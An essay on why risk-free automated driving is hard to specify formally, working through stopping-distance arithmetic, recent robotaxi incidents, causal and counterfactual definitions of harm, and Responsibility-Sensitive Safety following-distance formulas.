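# Defining risk-free automated driving, and why it resists formal description

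## Collision-free, risk-free and acceptable driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving, within stated conditions, without a human driving. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation that requires an ADS to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A draft from January also required freedom from "unreasonable safety risk", the legal term for risk above what society accepts, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These requirements reflect a larger hope that an automated car will put no one in danger and do no one wrong, but nobody has yet turned that hope into a complete formal specification.

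A specification here means a statement of required behaviour precise enough that a given drive either meets it or does not. "Stay below 25 km/h within 100 m of a school gate between eight and nine in the morning" is precise enough, whether or not it is a good rule, while "Take care near schools" is too vague. A specification mostly constrains the driving policy, the part of the system that maps what the car perceives to what it does next. The policy usually outputs a trajectory, which is a planned path with a speed at each point. It has to work only inside the operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. According to a law firm's summary of the UN draft, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and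 lighting, and the other road users the car will meet.

Harm means a setback to someone's life, health, property or other interests, and somebody has to decide which setbacks count. Formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity, so a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people carries a risk of one life. In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean the bad event, its cause or its probability, as the transport researcher Goodall (2016) points out in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes the risk a system poses in a single scene from the average risk it poses to society, such as its rate of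 fatal accidents. A fleet with a low average risk can still pose a high risk in a particular place, such as outside one school.

"Risk-free" therefore has two meanings. Literally, it means imposing no probability of harm on anyone. In practice, people use it for a car whose risk does not exceed some accepted level, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion.

### Three claims about the same drive

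Suppose a car returns to its depot without a scratch. Its operator can claim that the drive was collision-free, since the car neither hit anything nor was hit. The operator might also claim that the car exposed no one to a chance of harm, or that it did nothing wrongful, meaning that no decision built into the car or made by it breached its makers' or operators' duties to other people. These are three separate claims, and the lack of damage is evidence mainly for the first.

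A car overtakes a cyclist at 50 km/h with 30 cm between its mirror and her handlebar, and they don't collide because she rides steadily. Had she swerved round a pothole at that moment, the car might have killed her. A count of collisions misses this danger, but a risk calculation can include it. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) calculates risk from the car's uncertainty about where other road users are and from the severity of a possible impact. Because of that uncertainty, the risk is typically greater than zero even when the car and another road user only come close. It also matters whose risk is calculated. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision and uses two figures for each pair of vehicles, one for the danger that the other vehicle poses to the automated car and one for the danger that the car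 poses to it. These figures would differ greatly for the car and the bicycle, since the car's passenger was hardly in danger.

If a driver looking at his phone runs into the back of an automated car waiting at a red light, the automated car's drive was not collision-free, even though the car was not at fault. Being free of legal blame does not mean that it acted well, however. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, argues that an automated vehicle should protect people who are at fault as well as its own occupants. If the waiting car had detected the other one in time and had ten metres of empty road in front of it, one could reasonably ask why it did not move forward.

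Real driving can also be free of collisions without being free of risk. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some of them had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then driven on before the lights went off. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo reported no collisions and twelve citations (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations. In one of them, the car moved off while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

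The claim about exposure to harm is the hardest of the three to check from outside. In August 2026, a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of a two-year-old who had fallen on a crossing in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that her father says the car nearly ran her over, while Waymo says it would not have hit her. They agree that the car touched no one. They disagree about what would have happened if events had gone slightly differently, and video of the street cannot settle that without a model of what the car and the child might have done.

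### A van, a cyclist and an oncoming car

Consider a city street with one lane in each direction. A van stopped at the kerb hides the pavement behind it. A cyclist ahead of the automated car is about to move out around the van, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. There may be a child behind the van, though usually there is not.

The scene is ordinary enough that engineers use a similar one as a worked example. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) sets its case study on a straight inner-city road with parking lanes, where a pedestrian is about to step out between two parked vehicles. In *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas*, the urban planner Loro (2016) describes a pedestrian emerging from behind a kerbside van on a narrow street, so that the automated car must hit either the pedestrian or an oncoming car. He comments that a slower car could simply have braked.

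How much slower? Let the system need 0.5 s to react and then brake at 6 m/s². A car travelling at v metres per second covers 0.5v metres before the brakes bite and v²/(2 × 6) metres while they work, so its stopping distance d is

d = 0.5v + v²/12.

Solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within d metres: v = √(9 + 12d) − 3. If the child appears 8 m ahead, that speed is 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. At 4 m it is about 16 km/h, at 2 m about 10 km/h, and at 1 m just under 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. A car doing 30 km/h when the child appears at 8 m is only about 4 km/h too fast, but it is still moving at about 17 km/h when it reaches her.

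The child can step out when the car is 8 m from the front of the van or when it is 1 m away. A car that must be able to stop for her in either case has to slow to walking pace and then further as it approaches, and do so again at the next gap between parked vehicles. Passing a hundred metres of parked cars takes over a minute at just under 6 km/h, compared with twelve seconds at 30 km/h. Even this does not reach zero risk, since the permitted speed falls to zero as d does. Loro concludes that a car could avoid all chance of harming anyone only by staying parked at the dealership.

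The formula assumes that the child is in the car's path from the moment she becomes visible. Keeping further from the van gives the car more time, because the child has more ground to cover. But it also brings the car closer to the oncoming car, and leaves the cyclist less room if the car is overtaking her. Waiting behind the cyclist avoids crowding her but causes some delay. Every trajectory distributes small chances of harm among the child, the cyclist, the people in the oncoming car and the passenger, and none reduces the chance to zero for all of them.

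Stopping does not remove the risk, because a stationary car is an obstacle. The driver behind may run into it or pull out around it into the path of an oncoming car. Goodall notes that a complete stop is often unsafe on fast roads. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) made a similar point about a car that hangs back behind another vehicle, where the risk may be small at first and grow as traffic changes. Goodall also describes a driver who approaches a stationary queue at speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. A car that had to guarantee its safety would take evasive action in response to such false alarms every day, which Goodall calls "both impractical and dangerous".

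So somebody has to choose how much risk to run and who will bear it. This is why Goodall claims that "ethical decisions are needed whenever there is risk". Drivers make such decisions without a thought, as when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, which takes a little safety from one person and gives it to another. Deciding the width of a traffic lane also allocates risk, so the claim extends the word "ethical" to ordinary engineering, but I think it still stands. With automation, a programmer makes the choice in advance, perhaps years before, and the software then repeats it in every car. Goodall observes that any imbalance in the risk of crashing will then appear as an imbalance in actual crashes.

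Engineers can estimate the risk of hitting the hidden child. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) simulates the car's approach many times from the same starting position and speed. In each run, the car drives normally and brakes hard if a pedestrian appears. The estimated probability of safety is the share of runs that end without a collision. Engineers can use this method to find out whether one speed is safer than another, but not to determine whether a probability of 0.999 is high enough.

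A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 raised the same question for regulators. According to the preliminary account of the US accident investigator, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries. The formula above gives a stopping distance of about 8.6 m at 17 mph. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to the company's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

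That comparison takes the 17 mph as given and covers only the braking from there, whereas NHTSA was also concerned with the approach. In the notice that opened its investigation, published in *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency said it would examine whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's figures could be entirely correct without settling that question. The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Had the same car met the child at the same distance while doing 15 mph, and reacted and braked identically, it would have stopped short of her, because under steady braking the distance needed to slow from 17 mph to 6 is more than enough to stop from 15 (17² − 6² = 253, against 15² = 225). This does not prove that 17 mph was wrongful, since a lower speed would have prevented almost any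 crash of this kind. If every such finding counted as proof of wrongdoing, the only acceptable car would be the one that never leaves the dealership.

### The semantic gap

People broadly understand "appropriate caution", but no one has turned it into a specification. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of shortfall the semantic gap, the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. The paper attributes the gap to the unpredictability of the surroundings and of the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

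No list of driving situations stays complete, because city streets change and people will change how they behave around automated cars. The system itself adds uncertainty. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a learned classifier might give an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian, then give 26% for a human being and 67% for a road sign in the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye. The rule "brake for pedestrians" is therefore incomplete until someone decides how high the probability must be, and for how many frames, before the car brakes. Automation also transfers decisions away from human drivers. A human driver who meets an obstacle crosses the solid line to get round it when the road is clear. Other drivers expect this, and a car that stuck to the rule might be hit from behind. The traffic code could leave this exception to the driver's judgment,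 but an automated car has no driver to make that judgment.

Waymo's handling of school buses is a practical example of this gap. The company had given its cars features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and it also meant them to wait for a school bus with its lights flashing. Both intentions were reasonable, but they also needed an order of priority. In August 2025, a software release changed how the system predicted the behaviour of others, which sometimes led it to determine, while waiting, that it was in the bus's way and should move on. Waymo's recall filing describes the remedy as software that no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying put. This may not have been enough. NHTSA later opened a query into the remedy because most of the violations had come after Waymo reported it complete, though the company told Reuters that it had received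 no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times reports.

Burton and colleagues argue that letting a car learn good driving from examples only moves the difficulty of specifying it, since someone must then demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention, which requires stating the intention. Restricting the system does narrow the gap between intention and specification, whether by confining it to mapped districts, limiting what the learned components control, or having it pull over when a situation is ambiguous. They acknowledge that each restriction removes some of the intended function. Barring a car from streets with parked vans, for example, would make its specification much shorter, but few people would want to buy it.

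More work will close part of the gap. Engineers can measure how fast children run, how often one is behind a van and how hard a car can brake in the rain, and where data are missing they can write down an assumption and test it later. But they cannot measure how many seconds of a passenger's time justify a given chance of injuring a child, or how much the car may endanger the cyclist to protect the child. Even the case study in *What's Really Different with AI?* begins by assuming that its stakeholders want compliance with the traffic code and a lower net risk than human drivers cause in comparable conditions. Anyone writing a specification for the street with the van, or judging a car against one, needs to know which clauses are formulas that a drive can meet or fail, which depend on assumptions about the world, and which are moral choices that somebody has to make and answer for.

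## Deciding what counts as harm, and to whom

A specification for the street with the van starts by listing the harms the car must not cause and who can suffer them. Injury in a crash is the obvious first entry. Under the draft UN regulation, as quoted by Sidley, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". A car can satisfy both clauses and still seriously harm people.

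### Harm without a collision

If the car pulls out around the van and the oncoming driver has to brake hard, she loses a few seconds and gets a fright. Some disruption is unavoidable, because anyone who drives makes other people adjust. The draft UN regulation therefore deals only with "unreasonable" disruption to traffic, and in April 2026 the UK proposed guidance on what disruption is acceptable. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the proposal treats joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at an unprotected turn as normal interaction, although each may make others change speed. But nobody can check whether a drive meets this standard until someone replaces "unreasonable" with a figure, such as the hardest braking that the car may force on another driver.

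Near misses are harder to classify. If a car overtakes a cyclist with 30 cm to spare, she may be so shaken that she stops cycling to work, which most people would call a setback. If she never notices the car, she has run a risk but lost nothing. A specification could list fear as a harm and account for the chance of injury in the risk calculation. If it also listed closeness as a harm, it would count the chance of injury twice.

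The most serious cases concern the emergency services. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and pointed out that human drivers who obstruct responders can be fined or even jailed. The letter is good evidence that the problem recurs, but it contains no count of incidents to show how often.

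The news site Legal Reader reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Police officers trained for the situation moved the car without much delay. In San Francisco, a blackout left hundreds of Waymo cars standing at dark junctions, and some robotaxis blocked emergency vehicles. A car stalled in a junction hits nobody, but it may harm a patient several streets away whom its sensors will never detect. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*, a trade-press account of Morrison's views, lists long stops in a traffic lane among the "odd but annoying behaviors" of automated cars, though a stop that merely annoys a delivery driver is dangerous when it holds up an ambulance.

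Passengers can also be harmed without a collision. Legal Reader describes a Waymo car that drove into a police standoff in Los Angeles and another robotaxi that drove into a SWAT team's confrontation with an armed person in Atlanta. On at least three occasions, someone got stuck inside a Waymo vehicle, though all got out unhurt.

A car can also make an existing injury worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her, failed to detect her underneath it, and dragged her for 20 feet (6 m) before stopping. Cruise later received a $500,000 fine for leaving the dragging out of its incident report. A count of collisions would not include the dragging, so the list of harms needs a separate entry for aggravating an injury. That entry implies a duty to check what is under the car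 before moving it.

Crash statistics leave most of this out. An opinion piece on Streetsblog, a website about transport and street safety, cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. It adds that such figures do not capture blocked bike lanes or blocked emergency responders. A fleet could well prevent many crashes but delay some ambulances, and weighing these effects against each other requires a common measure of harm. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA intends to write standards and tests for how automated cars behave, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. Before it can test for obstruction, the agency will have to decide how long a car may delay a fire engine.

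### Whose harm counts

All the parties considered so far are human. In May 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, reviewed a proposal to include animals in the regulation's definition of "other road user". The proposal came from Sentient Futures, an organisation that campaigns for animals and other sentient beings. According to the session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts replied that the definition was critical and asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the matter to a July meeting in Brussels.

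Counting animals as road users changes what a specification requires, even if the draft already covered animals. A specification can mention deer solely because a deer may come through the windscreen. On that reasoning a hedgehog hardly matters, since hitting it endangers nobody in the car. Once the animal is a road user, its own injury is a reason to brake, however small the animal is. But a car on a country road in summer hits insects constantly, so a duty to avoid collisions with every creature that might be able to suffer would prevent it from driving at all.

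Insects are a problem only for a definition that protects all animals equally. A regulator could limit the duty to avoid harm to animals above a certain size, those the sensors can reliably detect, or those the car can avoid without endangering a person. Each limit has a different justification. A limit based on detection depends on the equipment, so better sensors would extend the duty to smaller animals. A limit based on the capacity to suffer would depend on biology that is still uncertain for insects, and on a moral view about how much an animal's suffering weighs against a cyclist's safety.

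A later proposed wording, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, divides road users into two classes. The first is those who use the road intentionally and know the traffic rules. The second is "sentient entities", such as children and animals, that may be in the car's path but cannot be expected to respond predictably to signals or rules. Grouping children with animals makes sense for prediction, because the child behind the van may run out just as a dog might, but it does not settle whether the car may brake hard for the dog when a cyclist is close behind the car.

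One related proposal for the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add animals to the examples of what a car may meet in test scenarios. A second, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would name animals and children as safety-relevant objects, including when they are under the vehicle. The pedestrian in the Cruise case was also under the vehicle, so this proposal would have covered that situation if it had named adults too. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so the definition may still change.

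### Worse off than what?

A list of harms is of little use without a way to tell when the car has caused one. Philosophers usually start from the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it (Richens, Beard and Thompson, *Counterfactual harm*, 2022).

The account needs a baseline, meaning what would have happened instead, and the choice of baseline can change whether something counts as harm. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl. Compared with an empty street, the car harmed her. Compared with the attentive human driver in Waymo's model, who would have hit her harder, it benefited her. Compared with the same car approaching slightly more slowly, it harmed her. All three judgments can be correct because each uses a different baseline.

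Suppose that during a blackout two robotaxis stall one behind the other in a narrow street, and an ambulance cannot get past them. If either car had been elsewhere, the other would still have blocked the road. On the counterfactual account, neither car harmed the patient, even if he died because the ambulance could not reach him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a related example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Since the cannonball would have killed him anyway, the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

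The counterfactual account also fails to distinguish harming people from failing to help them. In another stock example, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him. By the same reasoning, an automated car harms a stranded motorist if it drives past without offering a lift. Bradley concluded from such problems that philosophers should replace the concept of harm with less problematic ones. A car's designers can't easily do the same, because regulators and courts will still ask whether the car harmed someone.

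### A definition built on causal models

Beckers and colleagues try to repair the account with a formal theory of causation and a default. Their causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables or from circumstances outside the model. To find out what would have happened, the modeller sets one variable by hand and recomputes the rest. A utility function gives each outcome a number from 0, the worst, to 1, the best. The default, d, is a number on the same scale, and outcomes below it count as bad. An action harms a person if

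1. the utility of the actual outcome is below d, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than one with a higher utility for her.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left her worse off than she is.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The modeller switches the action to the alternative and recomputes the outcome, but may hold chosen variables at their actual values. The action was a cause if this produces the better outcome and no smaller part of the action would pass the same test. In Batman's case, the modeller removes the heart attack and holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He survives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The golf clubs example fails the first condition, as long as the default is that Robin has none.

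By this test, neither of the two stalled robotaxis harmed the patient on its own, because removing one would leave the other blocking the road. Removing both would clear the road, so together they did harm the patient. That is a sensible verdict on the event, but neither car would violate a specification written for a single car.

In the paper's driving example, Bob's automated car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The system allows a driver 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him and the other driver much more severely. Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, and the default is 1. His 0.5 is below the default, so the first condition for harm holds. To test the second, the modeller switches the action to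 "do nothing" while holding fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary one. Bob is then uninjured, so steering into the fence harmed him. The harm is not strict, because in reality doing nothing would have led to a utility of 0.

We can hold that fact fixed even though a car that did nothing would have hit the stationary one. As with the cannonball, a worse threat that never materialised does not undo the injury that Bob suffered. The manufacturer can still argue that harming Bob was justified, and the missing third condition expresses that argument formally.

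Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. If he could in fact have done this, adding "alert Bob" to the list of possible actions makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues claim only to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, not to decide between them.

The choice of alternatives matters just as much on the street with the van. If the only alternatives are braking and swerving once the child appears, a car that brakes at once may have no better option. If they also include approaching at 10 km/h, a better option probably existed. Waymo and NHTSA differed in this way over the Santa Monica incident.

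### Expected harm

Bob's case looks back at one event whose facts are known. A driving policy has to choose before anyone knows whether there is a child behind the van, so it needs a measure of the harm to expect. Richens and colleagues provide one by comparing the chosen action, a, with a default action, ā. If the action led to outcome y in circumstances x, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)).

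Here y\* ranges over the outcomes the default action might have had, P is the probability of each given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. Outcomes in which she would have been better off add to the harm, and the "max" stops outcomes in which she would have been worse off from cancelling it. Averaging h over the action's possible results gives the expected harm in advance. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default action.

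They illustrate the measure with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered without it.

The same arithmetic applies to the van, with invented numbers. Suppose the default policy injures ten pedestrians in a million passes. A second policy brakes earlier, which prevents six of those injuries and causes no others. A third swerves, which prevents eight but injures two cyclists who would otherwise have been unhurt. Both alternatives leave four people injured, but their expected harm, summed over everyone, is zero for braking and two for swerving.

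Richens and colleagues account for this difference by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. λ expresses the designer's aversion to causing harm, and no experiment can reveal its right value. Suppose that engineers improve the swerving policy until it prevents nine injuries while still causing two, so that it leaves three people injured rather than four. If each injury counts as −1, swerving scores −3 − 2λ and braking scores −4. A designer whose λ is above 0.5 will therefore choose braking, accepting one more injury overall to avoid causing two.

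Doctors and statisticians disagree about a similar trade-off. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) reports that Dawid and Senn defend treating patients whenever the average effect is positive, whereas Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to patients the treatment harms. Dawid and Senn's rule corresponds to λ = 0, at which the improved swerving policy ranks first.

The formula is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe the same child meeting both a car that brakes and a car that swerves. Records of actual drives therefore cannot supply the probability of y\*. It has to come from a causal model, and if the model is wrong, the calculated harm will be wrong too. Legal Reader mentions a Cruise car that delayed an ambulance carrying a man whom a bus had hit. The man died, and investigators found the car not at fault. To say whether the delay harmed him, someone would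 have to estimate his chances of surviving without it.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, for any system that learns only from what happened, there is some change in its environment after which it may choose a needlessly harmful action, whatever it optimises and even if it retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem is a reason not to rely on crash records alone as a training signal, but it proves only that such a change exists, not how likely it is on a real street.

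### The default is a moral choice

Both definitions take three inputs: a causal model, a utility function and a default. Evidence can show that a causal model is wrong. The utility function requires a judgment of how bad each injury is, and medicine has severity scores for this. The default is harder to justify by evidence, as Beckers and colleagues show with the example of a customer who leaves no tip. An American waiter relies on tips and almost always gets one, so Beckers and colleagues include the tip in the default and conclude that the customer harmed him. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the same behaviour harms no one. The causal model and the sums of money can be identical in both cases, so whether the customer did harm depends on what the waiter is entitled to expect.

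Anyone who sets a default for the street has to decide what its users are entitled to expect. A car that follows close behind the cyclist as she moves out around the van harms her if she is entitled to more room; otherwise, it merely fails to do her a favour. Traffic measurements can show how cyclists are usually treated, but that treatment may itself be unfair.

Beckers and colleagues criticise the default that Richens and colleagues use for the two treatments. If "no treatment" is the baseline, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. By the same reasoning, an automated car that never leaves the dealership harms nobody, including a person it could have driven to hospital. A second objection is that defaults based on good practice can hide harm. In Richens and colleagues' basic formula, the default action can never count as harm because it is compared with itself. Beckers and colleagues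 imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm. Likewise, if the default is whatever a competent and careful driver would do, a car that drives exactly that way and kills the child has done no harm.

Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline should depend on the question. We learn what the drug did to the patient by comparing it with no drug, but we judge a doctor who withheld a treatment that the guidelines required by comparing the patient's outcome with what would have happened under that treatment. This seems right, and it means that a single crash may need two baselines. Comparing the crash with the empty street shows what the child suffered because of the car, while comparing it with what a competent driver would have done shows whether the driving fell short.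 An operator who uses the competent driver to decide what the child suffered because of the car is using the wrong baseline.

Richens and colleagues also have a counterexample to the rival definition. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there is no rescue, so he dies either way. Yet if the modeller holds fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, the rescue succeeds, and the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. The condition for strict harm does not prevent this verdict, since a rescue attempt would not actually have left the soldier any worse off. Holding facts fixed gave a plausible verdict on Bob's fence but gives an implausible one here. Richens and colleagues would let the modeller choose which causal routes to count in each case, but Beckers and colleagues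 object that this makes it too easy to tailor the result.

Beckers and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is computationally intractable in general, but they expect this to matter little because practical models will have few variables. Richens and colleagues answer that the definition is then unusable for models with continuous quantities. A small model may well be enough for an investigator reconstructing one crash, but a car that has to compare thousands of trajectories several times a second would need something cruder.

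In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues measure harm as how far the actual utility falls below either the default or the utility of the best alternative outcome, whichever is lower. In their example, a manufacturer must choose whether its cars drive at the speed limit or at 80% of it. The chance of a fatal accident on a trip is one in a million at the limit and half that at the lower speed. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 for the faster car and 0.1 for the slower one, which favors the slower car. But they suppose that most people would still buy the faster one. To match that preference, they apply a weighting function that treats very small probabilities as zero, and the result then favors the faster car.

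This may accurately describe how people think about a familiar danger, but it is a weak reason for a manufacturer to ignore the danger. Beckers and colleagues themselves say that policymakers must weigh how people do treat small probabilities against how they ought to. Their example also counts only harm to the person in the car, who benefits from the higher speed by arriving sooner. The child behind the van gains nothing from that speed and has not been asked whether a one-in-a-million chance may be treated as zero.

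## Writing the no-collision condition and its assumptions

A collision is the easiest harm to define mathematically, since two bodies collide when they occupy the same place at the same time. A specification can require that the car's body never overlap with anyone else's. But whether the car meets that requirement depends partly on what other people do in the next few seconds, which no sensor can measure.

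Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known way to deal with this. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They first argue that absolute safety is impossible, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars on every side, cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore specifies how a car must drive so as not to cause a collision. It is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, but it uses formulas and parameters to define what is reasonable.

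### The following distance

Take two cars in one lane, the rear one automated. The front car may brake hard at any moment, and the rear car must be able to stop behind it. In the worst case, the rear car needs room for

- v_r·ρ, the distance it covers at its starting speed v_r during the response time ρ, before its brakes act;
- ½·a·ρ², the extra distance if it happens to be accelerating at a during that time;
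- (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min), the distance it then needs to stop from its new, higher speed, if it brakes at b_min.

The front car also moves forward while it stops. If its speed is v_f and it brakes no harder than b_max, it covers at least v_f²/(2·b_max), and the rear car can use that distance too. The safe gap is therefore

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative.

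Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The first two terms come to 21 m, and the front car's stopping distance is 25 m. The remaining term depends on how hard we assume the rear car can brake. The last column of the table gives the number of cars that could pass a point in an hour if each were 4.5 m long and kept exactly the safe gap.

| Assumed braking of the rear car | Safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
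|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | about 1,180 |
| 6 m/s² | about 36 m | about 1,760 |
| 8 m/s² | about 26 m | about 2,340 |

The same proof covers all three rows, but the assumption changes the gap by a factor of more than two. If the car keeps the gap calculated for braking at 8 m/s² but can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it will hit the stationary front car at about 56 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. The rear car cannot determine how well the front car can brake. A very high b_max makes the assumption safer, but as b_max approaches infinity, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The gap in the first row then grows to 81.5 m, and the lane carries about 840 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what every driver may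 assume about the others.

### From one gap to a whole drive

A safe gap at one moment does not make a whole drive safe. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a 2022 introduction to the logic of RSS, defines a rule as a condition that the car can check from present values, such as the gap and the speeds, and a "proper response" for when the condition fails. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* for *ρ* seconds, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start again while the gap is unsafe.

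The proof is by induction over time. The car starts from rest without having hit anything, and it cannot hit the car in front while the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the proper response to end without contact. That response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument then applies again, so the proof covers a drive of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the lane with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It also describes a proof-preserving translation of the model into Python.

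Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that the formula compares only where the two cars finally stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose the front car can brake at only 3 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², with the other figures as before. The formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car gains 2.5 m on the front car during the response time and another 2.5 m before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of 5 m. The original proof is still valid because it assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a term for the case where the rear car brakes harder.

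On a street with several road users, the car computes its proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the basic rules never require a car to speed up. If they also required it to accelerate away from someone approaching fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

RSS has a similar formula for cars that approach each other, as happens when the automated car pulls out around the van. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 8 m/s and the oncoming car at 12 m/s. Each may accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second, after which the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² and the oncoming car at 4 m/s², since RSS requires harder braking from the car in the wrong lane. The automated car needs about 17 m to stop and the oncoming car 37.5 m, so the safe gap is about 55 m. More than two-thirds of that gap is the oncoming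 car's stopping distance, so the automated car's guarantee depends on the other driver's brakes and attention as well as its own.

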